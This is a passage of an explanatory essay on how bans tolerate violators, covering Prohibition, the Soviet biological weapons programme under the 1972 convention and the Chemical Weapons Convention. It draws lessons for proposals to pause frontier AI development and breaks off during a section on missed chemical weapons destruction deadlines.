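# Tolerated noncompliance in technology bans and what it implies for pausing AI development

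## What it means for a ban to tolerate violators

A technology ban forbids people from making, studying, holding or using something. It may rest on a law, a treaty or a promise among researchers. Governments have banned nerve gas, weaponised germs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and, in the United States in the 1920s, alcohol. Proposals published in 2025 and 2026 would halt or slow the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence.

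Almost no ban stops everyone. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, and notes that both have had violators. A single violator therefore does not make a ban worthless, though much depends on how the other parties respond once they learn of the violation.

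*Tolerated noncompliance* is production or research that goes against a ban's rule or purpose and that enforcers know about but let continue. *Enforcers* are states or bodies with both the information and the power to expose or punish a violation. For example, a sheriff who smells an illegal whisky distillery has both, while a neighbour who smells it has the information but little power.

### Four ways to keep producing under a ban

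Writers on bans often fail to distinguish four situations: a written exemption, an undetected violation, a known violation that goes unpunished, and a disputed activity under an ambiguous rule. American Prohibition, which began in 1920 and lasted thirteen years, had all four at once. The National Prohibition Act, or Volstead Act, forbade anyone to make, sell, move or possess intoxicating liquor "except as authorized in this Act" (quoted in Newsom, 2005, *Some Kind of Religious Freedom*). The fullest contemporary account of what followed is the *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) by the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, a federal inquiry usually called the Wickersham Commission.

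The exemptions were generous. Rabbis, ministers and priests could obtain sacramental wine with a permit, and a doctor could prescribe a patient up to a pint of spirits every ten days. Druggists dispensed 1,369,862 gallons of spirits on prescription in the fiscal year 1923, according to official figures in *American Dry Laws* (1923), a wire story in New Zealand's Waimate Daily Advertiser. At a pint each, that makes about eleven million prescriptions, which matches the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP)'s yearly estimate for the period. These doctors, druggists and clergy, and the distillers who supplied the medicinal whisky, were *exempt producers* or their customers, because the written rules let them carry on. Some abused the permission. When the Treasury tightened its rules on sacramental wine, withdrawals fell by half, the official in charge told the Jewish Telegraphic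 Agency. Presumably much of the earlier wine was never used in services, though stricter paperwork may also have turned away some genuine congregations.

Illicit distillers are the clearest example of *covert producers*, actors who break a ban and hide it, whether or not anyone finds out later. Federal officers reported seizing 2,375 stills in 1913. In 1929 federal and state officers together seized more than twelve times as many, but the commission thought that at least as many stills were running at the end of any period as at its start. It could not count the hidden stills, so it relied on indirect evidence. Good whisky was on sale almost everywhere at prices that people of means could pay, and the output of corn sugar, which had few lawful uses, had grown sixfold in ten years. People were clearly distilling on a large scale, but officers cannot tolerate a particular still if they don't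 know it exists.

Many speakeasies, the unlicensed bars of Prohibition, operated openly, some of them under official protection. In the St. Louis courts in 1926, 487 people pleaded guilty to liquor offences or lost at trial. Four went to prison, none for more than sixty days, and judges suspended 93 per cent of the fines. This is tolerated noncompliance in the strict sense, because the police caught the violators and the courts convicted them but imposed little punishment.

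Enforcement was also uneven. A federal survey in 1930 rated it "fairly normal" in 101 of the 105 counties of Kansas, while New York had repealed its own prohibition law in 1923 and left most enforcement to federal agents. The agents mostly caught hired hands and rarely the men who financed them. This is *selective enforcement*, which means applying a rule strictly to some violators and leniently, or not at all, to others. Money was part of the reason. The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement described local politicians suspending or obstructing enforcement when inspectors looked into large violations or tried to revoke abused permits.

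Home wine-making is hard to classify because federal courts disagreed about whether it was illegal. One clause of the Act exempted from its penalties anyone who made "non-intoxicating cider and fruit juices" for use at home. Another section defined intoxicating liquor as anything with at least half a per cent of alcohol. Some courts applied that definition to the clause, which made home wine illegal. Others did not, because applying it would have left the clause with no effect, and they required a jury to decide in each case whether the wine was intoxicating. The government could have asked the Supreme Court to settle the question but never did, and it even gave aid to manufacturers of ready-prepared materials for home wine.

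A household fermenting grapes in 1925 could honestly believe it was obeying the law, so "violation" is too strong a word for what it did. Disputed activity starts to become tolerated noncompliance when the people who could settle whether it is legal think it defeats the ban's purpose but leave the question open. The commission came close to describing home production this way when it said that officials had virtually given up enforcement there, "at the price of nullification to that extent".

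A hidden violation becomes tolerated once an enforcer learns of it and says nothing, even if the public never hears of it. The enforcer may stay silent for fear that other parties would copy the violator, for example. Exempt production falls outside the strict definition as long as it serves the purpose the rules allow. It still belongs in any comparison of bans, because exemptions affect what everyone else does.

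Under Prohibition, the exemption for industrial alcohol became a source of illegal liquor. The Act let factories have alcohol that had been treated to make it undrinkable, and bootleggers removed the additives. The Director of Prohibition estimated that 9 million proof gallons (gallons of half-strength alcohol) were diverted in the year to June 1930, and a statistician estimated 15 million. Either figure is several times the volume of medicinal spirits in 1923. Exemptions also divide an industry. Distillers could go on making industrial alcohol and medicinal whisky, while brewers had to find buyers for beer with almost no alcohol or shut down, a situation that the commission called "full of possibilities of trouble". Whoever keeps an exempt plant running also keeps its equipment and trained staff, and so could quickly start making the banned product.

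### The parts of a ban

Every ban needs a *rule* that defines what it forbids and a *scope* that sets which actors, activities and stages it covers. CNAS distinguishes between agreements that stop a technology from spreading to new actors, those that forbid developing or stockpiling a weapon, those that only cap its numbers, and those that restrict its use in war. Scope can be very narrow. The ban on lasers that blind permanently still lets armies use lasers that dazzle temporarily, and CNAS cites this narrowness as one reason the ban has held. It also argues that simple rules last longer than ambiguous ones, and the home-wine clause supports this.

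*Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow relied at first on satellites and other remote sensing, and later also on data exchanges and on-site inspections, as Podvig and Woolf (2019) describe in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. The standard was to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to offset it, and neither side expected to catch every violation. How early is early enough depends on the *breakout time*, which is the time a violator needs, from the start of the breach, to obtain the capability the ban is meant to prevent. If the breakout time is three months, for example, a yearly inspection is of little use.

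Somebody must then *find* a breach, or judge that the evidence amounts to one. No independent body did this for the nuclear treaties. Each government reached its own conclusion and could take its complaint to a joint commission. A finding also has to convince others. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls that when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, it persuaded few allies, and many came to doubt American evidence in general as a result.

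The *response* comes last and can be anything from a private complaint to sanctions or withdrawal. One response is a *reactive violation*, in which a party breaks the rule because it has learned that another party did.

### Detection without a response

Fred Charles Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that detecting violations was at most half the problem with bans, though most debate dwells on it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains from the breach to outweigh the consequences. In a 1961 article he added that a violator will also try to discourage, get round or absorb any reaction to the breach.

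A little algebra makes the point sharper. Let *p* be the chance that an enforcer detects a breach, and *r* the chance that it responds once it has. Let *G* be the violator's gain if nobody acts, and *L* the loss that a response imposes beyond taking the gain away. On average the breach pays whenever

(1 − *pr*) × *G* > *pr* × *L*.

If a response only restores the earlier balance, *L* is zero, and a violator can expect to gain from cheating unless detection and response are both certain. Roberts quotes Iklé's summary of the cheater's view: "heads you lose, tails we're even". Now suppose inspectors catch nine breaches in ten but governments act on only one in ten of those. The loss must then be about ten times the gain to deter anyone. Perfect inspection would reduce that only to nine times, while raising the chance of a response to one half, with no better inspection, would reduce it to about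 1.2 times. Real violators do not know these odds and may not care about averages, but a ban can fail at either step because the two probabilities multiply.

In three disputes that Podvig and Woolf recount, the second step varied but the first did not. Each time, the United States detected what it considered, or could have considered, a breach.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. In the early 1980s the United States saw the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. American officials objected repeatedly from 1983, and Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Americans insisted that it be dismantled and signaled that the Senate might not approve the next arms treaty while it stood. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to take down the radar, which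 had always been of doubtful military use.

The second case involved the START treaty, which was in force from 1994 to 2009 and barred the parties from adding warheads to existing types of missile. In 2007 Russia tested an existing single-warhead missile with several warheads on it and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The change let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. The United States apparently decided not to press the matter, and the treaty's joint commission agreed that a red-painted box on the missile's container would mark it as new. Arguably, this breach was more dangerous than the first but drew a milder response, a reinterpretation that made the missile legal.

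In the third, the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty forbade. Russia denied the accusation. The United States showed its evidence to some allies but never released it to Russia or the public, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

Podvig and Woolf attribute the difference mainly to politics: the radar came down because both governments wanted the wider arms control process to survive, and by 2019 neither was in a position to defend the missile treaty. They chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. The cases also involve only two parties, each with an obvious stake in the other's conduct, whereas most members of a large treaty may have no such stake. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations,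 and East Asian states little in Iraq's.

### What a halt to AI would restrict

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the projects that build them. Because the frontier moves, a rule about it needs some measure of which projects count. The usual candidate is *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a decimal point. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to complete 10^26 of them, while ten thousand such chips running together nonstop would need about four months. Calculation on that scale takes a great many chips and a lot of electricity, which is why people who want to limit AI so often start with compute.

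A *ban* in the ordinary sense has no end date. A *moratorium* or *pause* is a halt meant to be temporary, whether by law, treaty, funding rule or voluntary promise. *Pacing* slows the advance of AI capabilities without stopping development. Under a ban or a pause, a forbidden training run is a violation however small the advance it brings. Under pacing, developers keep training models and break the rule by advancing too fast, so an enforcer has to measure their speed, just as it would have to count missiles under a treaty that caps their number. A pause poses a further problem, because a violator has to stay hidden only until it ends to come out with a lead.

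### What to ask of each ban

Bans on germs, refrigerants and computer chips have little in common technically, so a comparison has to put the same questions to each:

1. Who kept producing, and did the rules exempt them or did they hide?
2. Who knew, and when? Governments may know years before the public does.
3. What did those who knew do about it?
4. How long did the production go on?
5. What happened to the ban?

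In 1931 the commission judged that Americans were still drinking less than before Prohibition, but that drinking had risen steadily after the first few years. Its summary stressed its opposition to repeal, according to an editorial note to Hoover (1931), the president's message on the report, but repeal came two years later. The commission also found that the public in many cities had never wanted the law enforced. That could have led to both the leniency and the repeal, so the speakeasies and the lenient judges of St. Louis did not necessarily cause the ban to end.

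## The Soviet biological weapons programme under the 1972 convention

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union helped write the text and, with the United States and Britain, became one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official papers. In the same period, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme, which continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

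The treaty followed President Richard Nixon's announcement in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. The army had destroyed its stocks by 1972. Britain, which no longer had a programme either, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, which diplomats had until then always discussed together with poison gas. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from the Center for International and Security Studies at the University of Maryland (CISSM), reports that American and Soviet negotiators then removed on-site inspection and a ban on research from the British draft.

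### The decision to expand

Moscow's reasons for doing the opposite of Washington are still partly guesswork, because the Soviet files on the decision remain closed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) bases its account largely on interviews that Zilinskas and the historian Milton Leitenberg held with scientists from the programme's civilian side. None of those scientists had the clearance to know what the Politburo or the General Staff discussed.

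In this account, biologists pushed for the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and wanted money for genetic engineering. He argued that the Pentagon would probably use the new techniques to make weapons. Colleagues attributed to him, perhaps wrongly, the remark that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the army's older germ programme, also needed a way to justify his work, since some officers saw no use for such weapons in a country with nuclear missiles.

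Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, and CISSM dates it to the end of 1971. By either account, Soviet leaders had already decided to break the ban when they signed it in 1972.

### Biopreparat and its cover

The Soviet Union hid the expanded programme inside a real civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs and food supplements. According to Zilinskas, a top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that took orders from a new directorate of the General Staff. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who inspected several of its institutes, dated its founding to 1973 in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Biopreparat ran a research programme called Ferment to develop weapons against people, and the Ministry of Agriculture ran another, Ekology, to develop weapons against livestock and crops.

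According to lecture slides from CISSM, each institute had two cover stories, or "legends". The first, for local people, was that the institute did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of its work was civilian. The second, for staff who had to know more, was that the rest was defensive, which the convention allows. Only people with a special clearance learned officially that the institute was developing weapons. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance. Many of the others must have guessed, and Igor Domaradski, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought only a child could have missed the purpose.

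This secrecy makes it hard to say how big the programme was. The slides list five main Biopreparat facilities and forty others, including plants kept ready to make weapons in wartime. Adding five military sites and five agricultural institutes brings the total to 55, but one of the military sites probably did only defensive work, and the ministry also had its own standby plants. Staff counts depend even more on how the programme is defined, as the figures of 30 and 4,200 for Koltsovo show. Kelly thought that the military institutes, which no foreign inspector has visited, were at the centre of the programme and Biopreparat was at its edge.

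Still, nobody disputes that the Soviet programme was the largest of its kind. According to figures that Chas Bartolome (2022), in *Biopreparat*, takes from Leitenberg and Zilinskas, it was also the longest of the twentieth century, lasting about 65 years from 1928, compared with 27 for the American programme and 16 for the Iraqi one.

According to the CISSM slides, the first genetically engineered weapons were tested and ready for production in about 1990, nearly twenty years after the decision. Everything in the stockpile came from older methods. The breakout time was therefore long for the new weapons but zero for the old ones, because the Soviet Union had never stopped making them.

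### Sverdlovsk and the years of open accusation

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from Compound 19, a military biological facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that American intelligence worked out the likely cause within about a year. Rumours reached an émigré newspaper in Frankfurt in October 1979, but the CIA at first thought the evidence too thin. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. In March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that the evidence "points strongly to an illegal store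 of biological agents". That month the State Department rejected the story about meat and asked for confidential talks between medical experts.

The talks achieved nothing useful. According to the CISSM slides, the United States protested formally six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente. Around 1982 officials in Washington studied how to bring a formal charge. In 1984, in its first report on arms control compliance, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of maintaining "an offensive biological warfare program". The Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the charge in *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet of 1986 that illustrated the alleged programme's scope. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), by the State Department official then responsible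 for the US compliance reports, reviews those reports and traces the charge through the following decades.

Outsiders had grounds for doubt. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, pointed out that most of it was second-hand. As late as 1989, he told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. Washington had also weakened its case by linking Sverdlovsk to its accusations that Soviet allies were using a toxin, called "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Those accusations had persuaded few U.S. allies, and investigators later found them unsubstantiated.

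Meselson changed his mind after he was able to lead a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. His group reported in 1994 that the victims' locations matched a plume of spores blown from the compound by the wind. This settled where the anthrax had come from, fifteen years after the outbreak, but experts still disagreed about how much had escaped and what it was for. Meselson's estimate was small enough to be consistent with defensive research, while veterans of the American weapons programme thought the true quantity was far larger.

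The Soviet Union faced no serious consequences in these years. Kelly wrote that no concerted international response followed Sverdlovsk. Boris Yeltsin, then the Communist Party chief in the region, later recalled that the head of the KGB had telephoned the defence minister and told him to scrap the site. By Yeltsin's account, the military moved the laboratories elsewhere. A new plant opened at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Somewhat like the suspended fines in St. Louis during Prohibition, the American accusations carried little penalty, and the Soviet Union never had to answer them in court.

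### Pasechnik and the private protest

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), a set of Kremlin papers with commentary. Kelly also puts the defection late in 1989, but Zilinskas gives March of that year. British officials passed on what he told them to the Americans, who had lacked this information. President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta that December and did not raise the matter.

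Soviet leaders had already begun to remove evidence of the programme. The CISSM slides describe Politburo discussions in November 1986, when negotiators were working on a chemical weapons treaty with on-site inspections and Soviet leaders expected foreign visitors. The Politburo set a timetable of about eighteen months for destroying the stockpile and the equipment for filling weapons. The military and Biopreparat repeatedly obtained extensions, into 1990, and advanced research never stopped. The prospect of inspection under a different treaty therefore did more to shrink the arsenal than several years of public accusation, although the purpose was at least partly to leave less for inspectors to find.

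Hoffman's documents also show that few officials wanted to admit the truth. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry drafted a modest proposal to exchange some information with the United States and to tell the West that the country was investigating Sverdlovsk. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything the country had said before. The Foreign Ministry backed down within a week.

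On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow privately delivered a joint démarche, or formal protest, telling Soviet officials that they knew of a large secret programme. The CISSM slides sum up their message as "Let's settle quietly." The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, sent Gorbachev a slanted account of the programme, so Gorbachev knew at least part of the truth from then on.

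Secretary of State James Baker gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the subject later that week, and Bush raised it with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. In August Shevardnadze replied, "We have no biological weapons," using talking points that a group in Zaikov's office had drafted. By then, even officials who knew about the programme routinely denied it. When Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, brought the Foreign Ministry a draft reply to the démarche, the deputy minister said he was aware that "none of what is written here is true".

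Private pressure got inspectors into Soviet institutes, which public accusation had failed to do. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes. Negotiations over the terms of the visit had given the hosts time to clean up. Staff closed some rooms on the pretext of quarantine and gave false explanations for equipment. When technicians at one institute admitted to a line of research, their superiors contradicted them. The visits made the team more suspicious.

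The Soviet side then insisted on visiting American sites, and its inspectors toured four of them in December 1991. They found the derelict remains of the programme that Nixon had ended and claimed that the United States was keeping it in reserve. Alibekov took part in both sets of visits. He defected to the United States in 1992, became known as Ken Alibek, and confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived the visiting inspectors.

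Strictly speaking, the two Western governments did not tolerate the programme in 1990 and 1991, since they were pressing Moscow to end it. But they kept the best evidence to themselves. The general American accusation had been public since 1984, but the other members of the convention were not told that a director of one of the main institutes had now confirmed it.

### Admission and the Trilateral Agreement

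Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told Bush in February 1992 that the accusations were true. In April he signed a decree committing Russia to the convention, and in May he admitted publicly that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. According to the CISSM slides, American officials had pressed him to go public. He also promised to dismiss the generals and officials who had run the programme, but never did.

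In August, after another defector reported that illegal work was continuing, Britain and the United States protested again. They met with Russia in Moscow, and on 14 September 1992 the three governments issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The statement also set up working groups on subjects including past programmes and the conversion of laboratories to civilian use. Zilinskas and the CISSM slides both describe the statement as also promising access to the military institutes. Kelly, who took part in all the visits, recalled that procedures for visiting the military sites soon became the main subject of negotiation.

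British and American teams visited four civilian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, one of which they had already seen in 1991. At three of them they saw signs of large-scale biological work since 1975, including production in hardened buildings. But because each round covered only four sites, the Russians could define a site by its legal boundary and keep the inspectors out of the building next door. They offered access to neighbouring buildings only if the inspectors gave up another site on their list.

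Reciprocity also did damage, by turning a procedure meant to investigate a known violator into an exchange between equals. In early 1994 Russian inspectors visited two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer and a government animal disease laboratory in the United States, as well as a vaccine firm in Britain. Pfizer let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The visits alarmed the drug industry, whose cooperation any later inspection system would need.

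The three sides held two technical meetings in 1994. Britain and the United States described their old weapons programmes in confidence, but Russia's presentation fell far short of what they expected. The three sides never agreed on terms for the military sites. According to Kelly, the last step was a letter in April 1996 from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state, who did not answer it.

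This fits the definition of tolerated noncompliance better than anything before it. Russia had admitted the old violation but would not show that it had ended, and the two governments best placed to object let the matter drop. If the weapons work had stopped, though, they may have been tolerating only concealment.

### Why the enforcers did not do more

Lack of proof explains much of the weak response before 1989. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, reports that they judged American intelligence on the programme meagre and often dubious in the 1970s and only somewhat better in the 1980s. Officials in Washington were still sure enough to accuse Moscow in public, but they had trouble persuading others. Lack of proof explains much less after Pasechnik's defection and the visits, and after Yeltsin's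 admission it applies only to what Russia was still doing.

The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was going on at the same time, shows that the United States had leverage over Moscow in 1990. The United States had made the next arms treaty depend on settling that dispute, and Moscow gave way. Neither Hoffman nor Kelly records any such threat over germ weapons, so the United States chose to use its leverage elsewhere.

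The comparison is not quite fair, because satellites could confirm that the radar had been dismantled, and the Soviet military lost little by giving it up. Nobody could have confirmed from orbit that a microbiology institute had changed its purpose, so a Soviet promise to stop the biological weapons programme would have given much less assurance.

The remaining explanation is the wish to protect Gorbachev and other agreements. The agenda of the Washington summit of June 1990 covered German unification, the Soviet economic crisis and the standoff with the Baltic republics (National Security Archive 2020). The CISSM slides conclude that London and Washington did not want to weaken Gorbachev further, and later felt the same about Yeltsin. Kelly recalled that the political situation had softened the pressure, and wrote that by the mid-1990s the biological weapons programme was competing for attention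 with other Russian business that looked easier to settle.

Of the three explanations, this one fits the timing best, but it rests on the judgement of a participant and a historian. No published memorandum shows an official deciding to go easy on Moscow for Gorbachev's sake. Pressure on Gorbachev and later Yeltsin may also have had limited effect because neither controlled the programme. The KGB managed what Gorbachev heard, and Yeltsin complained that his own deputies could not find out what was happening. If the leaders lacked control, a harsher response might have brought down a reformer without opening any of the military laboratories.

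American penalties could also work against their own purpose. In April 2002 the United States refused to certify that Russia was complying with the convention. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, noted that the decision hampered the American programme for reducing the threat from Russia's weapons complex. The main effect was to slow the dismantling of the complex that Washington was complaining about.

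### What the missing inspections explain

The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, has a veto. The CISSM slides conclude that without verification a state can cheat on a strategic weapons treaty for eighteen years. Zilinskas lists six reasons for the Soviet decision, including a good chance of keeping the programme secret.

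Inspections might have deterred the expansion or made it harder, but their absence does not explain why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons. The Soviet Union had had a programme since 1928, and its generals and scientists benefited from it. Even without inspectors, the Americans suspected the programme by 1980. The lack of inspections had its clearest effect after that, when each accuser had to rely on its own secret intelligence and Moscow could refuse entry without breaking any further rule. When visits finally happened, the parties had to bargain over every detail while the hosts cleaned up the sites.

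Even inspectors with access had trouble, because the convention permits or bans work according to its purpose. A member may hold dangerous germs for protective or other peaceful uses, in types and amounts that those uses justify. A laboratory that tests vaccines can look much like one that develops weapons. The Soviet Union exploited this similarity by using the "defensive" legend inside its own institutes, and under Vladimir Putin Russia again claimed that all the Soviet work had been defensive. Kelly doubted that any inspection procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. In Iraq, where UN inspectors had far more intrusive powers, the government denied having a biological weapons programme until a defector revealed it.

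From the mid-1960s, according to the CISSM slides, the FBI and the US army fed Moscow false information about American germ research. After Nixon's announcement, they also suggested that the United States had secretly kept an offensive programme. The campaign, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas called "a horrendous mistake", stopped after an official heard about it in mid-1971 and told the White House's national security staff.

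At most, the American campaign of hints gave people who already wanted the Soviet expansion another argument for it. If the campaign had caused the expansion, the Soviet violation would have been a reaction to a breach that never happened. According to the slides, however, no available Politburo paper mentions the hints, and none of the scientists interviewed had heard of them. Senior Soviet intelligence officers probably knew that the American programme had ended. Soviet officials also had other sources of mistrust. Their military intelligence service habitually exaggerated American strength, and a Soviet delegation that toured the former American laboratories in August 1972 complained that the visit was superficial.

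From 1995 a negotiating group worked on a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would have added verification to the convention, including the inspections it lacked. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. According to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), it also rejected the negotiations themselves, which few governments had expected. Kelly thought that the drug industry's anger over the Pfizer visits had contributed to the decision. Some observers also suspected that Washington wanted to avoid questions about US defensive research that had only just come to light.

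At the review conference that autumn, American delegates named countries they accused of cheating and asked for tough language on violators. Rissanen reported that the accused countries resisted, and so did other members, who feared that admitting secret programmes existed without acting on them would itself undermine the convention.

The protocol might not have worked. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2022), concluded that the talks had failed to produce a regime strong enough to give confidence that states were complying, and questioned whether governments should want a similar protocol now.

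### Russia and the convention in 2026

American findings on Russia have changed more than the publicly available evidence has. In 2005 the State Department judged that Russia still had an offensive programme. In 2010 it found no sign that Russia's research at the time broke the convention, but it could not tell whether Russia had disposed of what it inherited from the Soviet programme, and in 2020 it still could not. In 2021 it again explicitly accused Russia of having an offensive programme. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), as quoted by The Washington Times (2025), states that this programme has "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one.

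Three military institutes have stayed closed to foreign inspectors throughout, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russian behaviour or American confidence changed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas allowed that Russia may have kept parts of the programme, or that the situation may be better than people fear.

Russia denies any violation of the convention. Vorontsov (2024), in *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov, Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told the other members that Russia "consistently implements all of its provisions". Russia has also accused other members. In 2022 it alleged violations by Ukraine and the United States, called a formal meeting of the members and complained to the Security Council. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) recounts that the members could not agree on whether the charges had merit. In May 2026 a Russian ambassador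 accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, and the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* cites Germany's failure to file its yearly declaration as grounds for suspicion. Because the convention has no inspectors, disproving a false charge is about as hard as proving a true one.

Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of the group's session in August 2026, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text of its report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had settled almost all of the passage on verification, but it only lists what future discussions might cover and would not provide for any inspections. The Italian ambassador, who had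 presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

Officials and analysts have proposed using AI to help detect secret programmes, but Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, found these ideas largely untested and in some cases politically contentious. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists the working group's last scheduled session for 7 to 11 December 2026.

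## Chemical weapons: permitted stocks, late destruction and secret programmes

Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Its 193 members promise never to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks their declarations and watches the destruction. Its staff answer to an Executive Council of 41 member states and to a yearly conference of all members. Drafters of AI treaties have since borrowed from these arrangements.

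### The permitted tonne

The convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and the type and amount held fit that use. Because the definition depends on purpose, a waterworks can legally keep chlorine to treat water, but filling a bomb with it is banned. The definition also covers nerve agents that have not been invented yet.

Inspectors have trouble judging what an agent is for, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed, so the drafters also limited the quantities of the most dangerous agents. Schedule 1, the strictest of the treaty's three lists, contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas. A member may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may never have more than one tonne in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

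The main production site must be a single small facility, which the government declares in advance and the OPCW inspects. One other facility may make up to ten kilograms a year for protective work, and the same limit applies to each facility that makes the agents for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare their production. Members may transfer the agents only to other members, normally with thirty days' notice to the OPCW. The recipient may not pass them on.

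Armies want the real agents to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes, and one old cancer drug is itself on the list. The permitted tonne is about one forty-thousandth of what Russia declared when it joined, so the exempt producers have no arsenal in any ordinary sense. They do keep equipment and trained staff, as the makers of medicinal whisky did under Prohibition. The biological treaty exempts protective work without setting any figure. A numerical limit is an improvement because an inspector can weigh a stock and compare it with the limit, although this does not help with a stock that a member never declares.

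### Police work and war

The list of permitted purposes also includes "law enforcement including domestic riot control". A separate article forbids members from using riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. The negotiators could not agree whether police could use anything stronger than tear gas, and left "law enforcement" undefined.

In October 2002 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol based on relatives of the anaesthetic fentanyl and then stormed the building. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the aerosol. Russia regarded the operation as lawful policing, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention formally accused it of a breach. Several governments had studied similar agents for their own police or soldiers, so they had an interest in leaving open whether such use was legal.

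In December 2021 the members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with Russia opposed, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not count as law enforcement. They had left the question open for nineteen years, much as American officials did with home wine-making.

Members also disagree about which uses of riot control agents, such as tear gas, count as policing and which count as warfare. A 1975 executive order still lets US forces use tear gas in war for some defensive purposes, such as rescuing downed pilots. Many US allies consider this a breach of the convention. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using riot control agents and a choking agent against Ukrainian troops. That November the OPCW confirmed tear gas in samples from the Ukrainian front but did not say who had used it.

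### The missed deadline of 2012

The convention gave owners of chemical weapons ten years to destroy them, until 29 April 2007. The members could extend the deadline by at most five years, to 29 April 2012. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 27,800, together more than nine-tenths of all declared stocks. When the final deadline passed, the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stock and Russia about 62 per cent. The two countries still held some 18,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that they had no legal right to keep.

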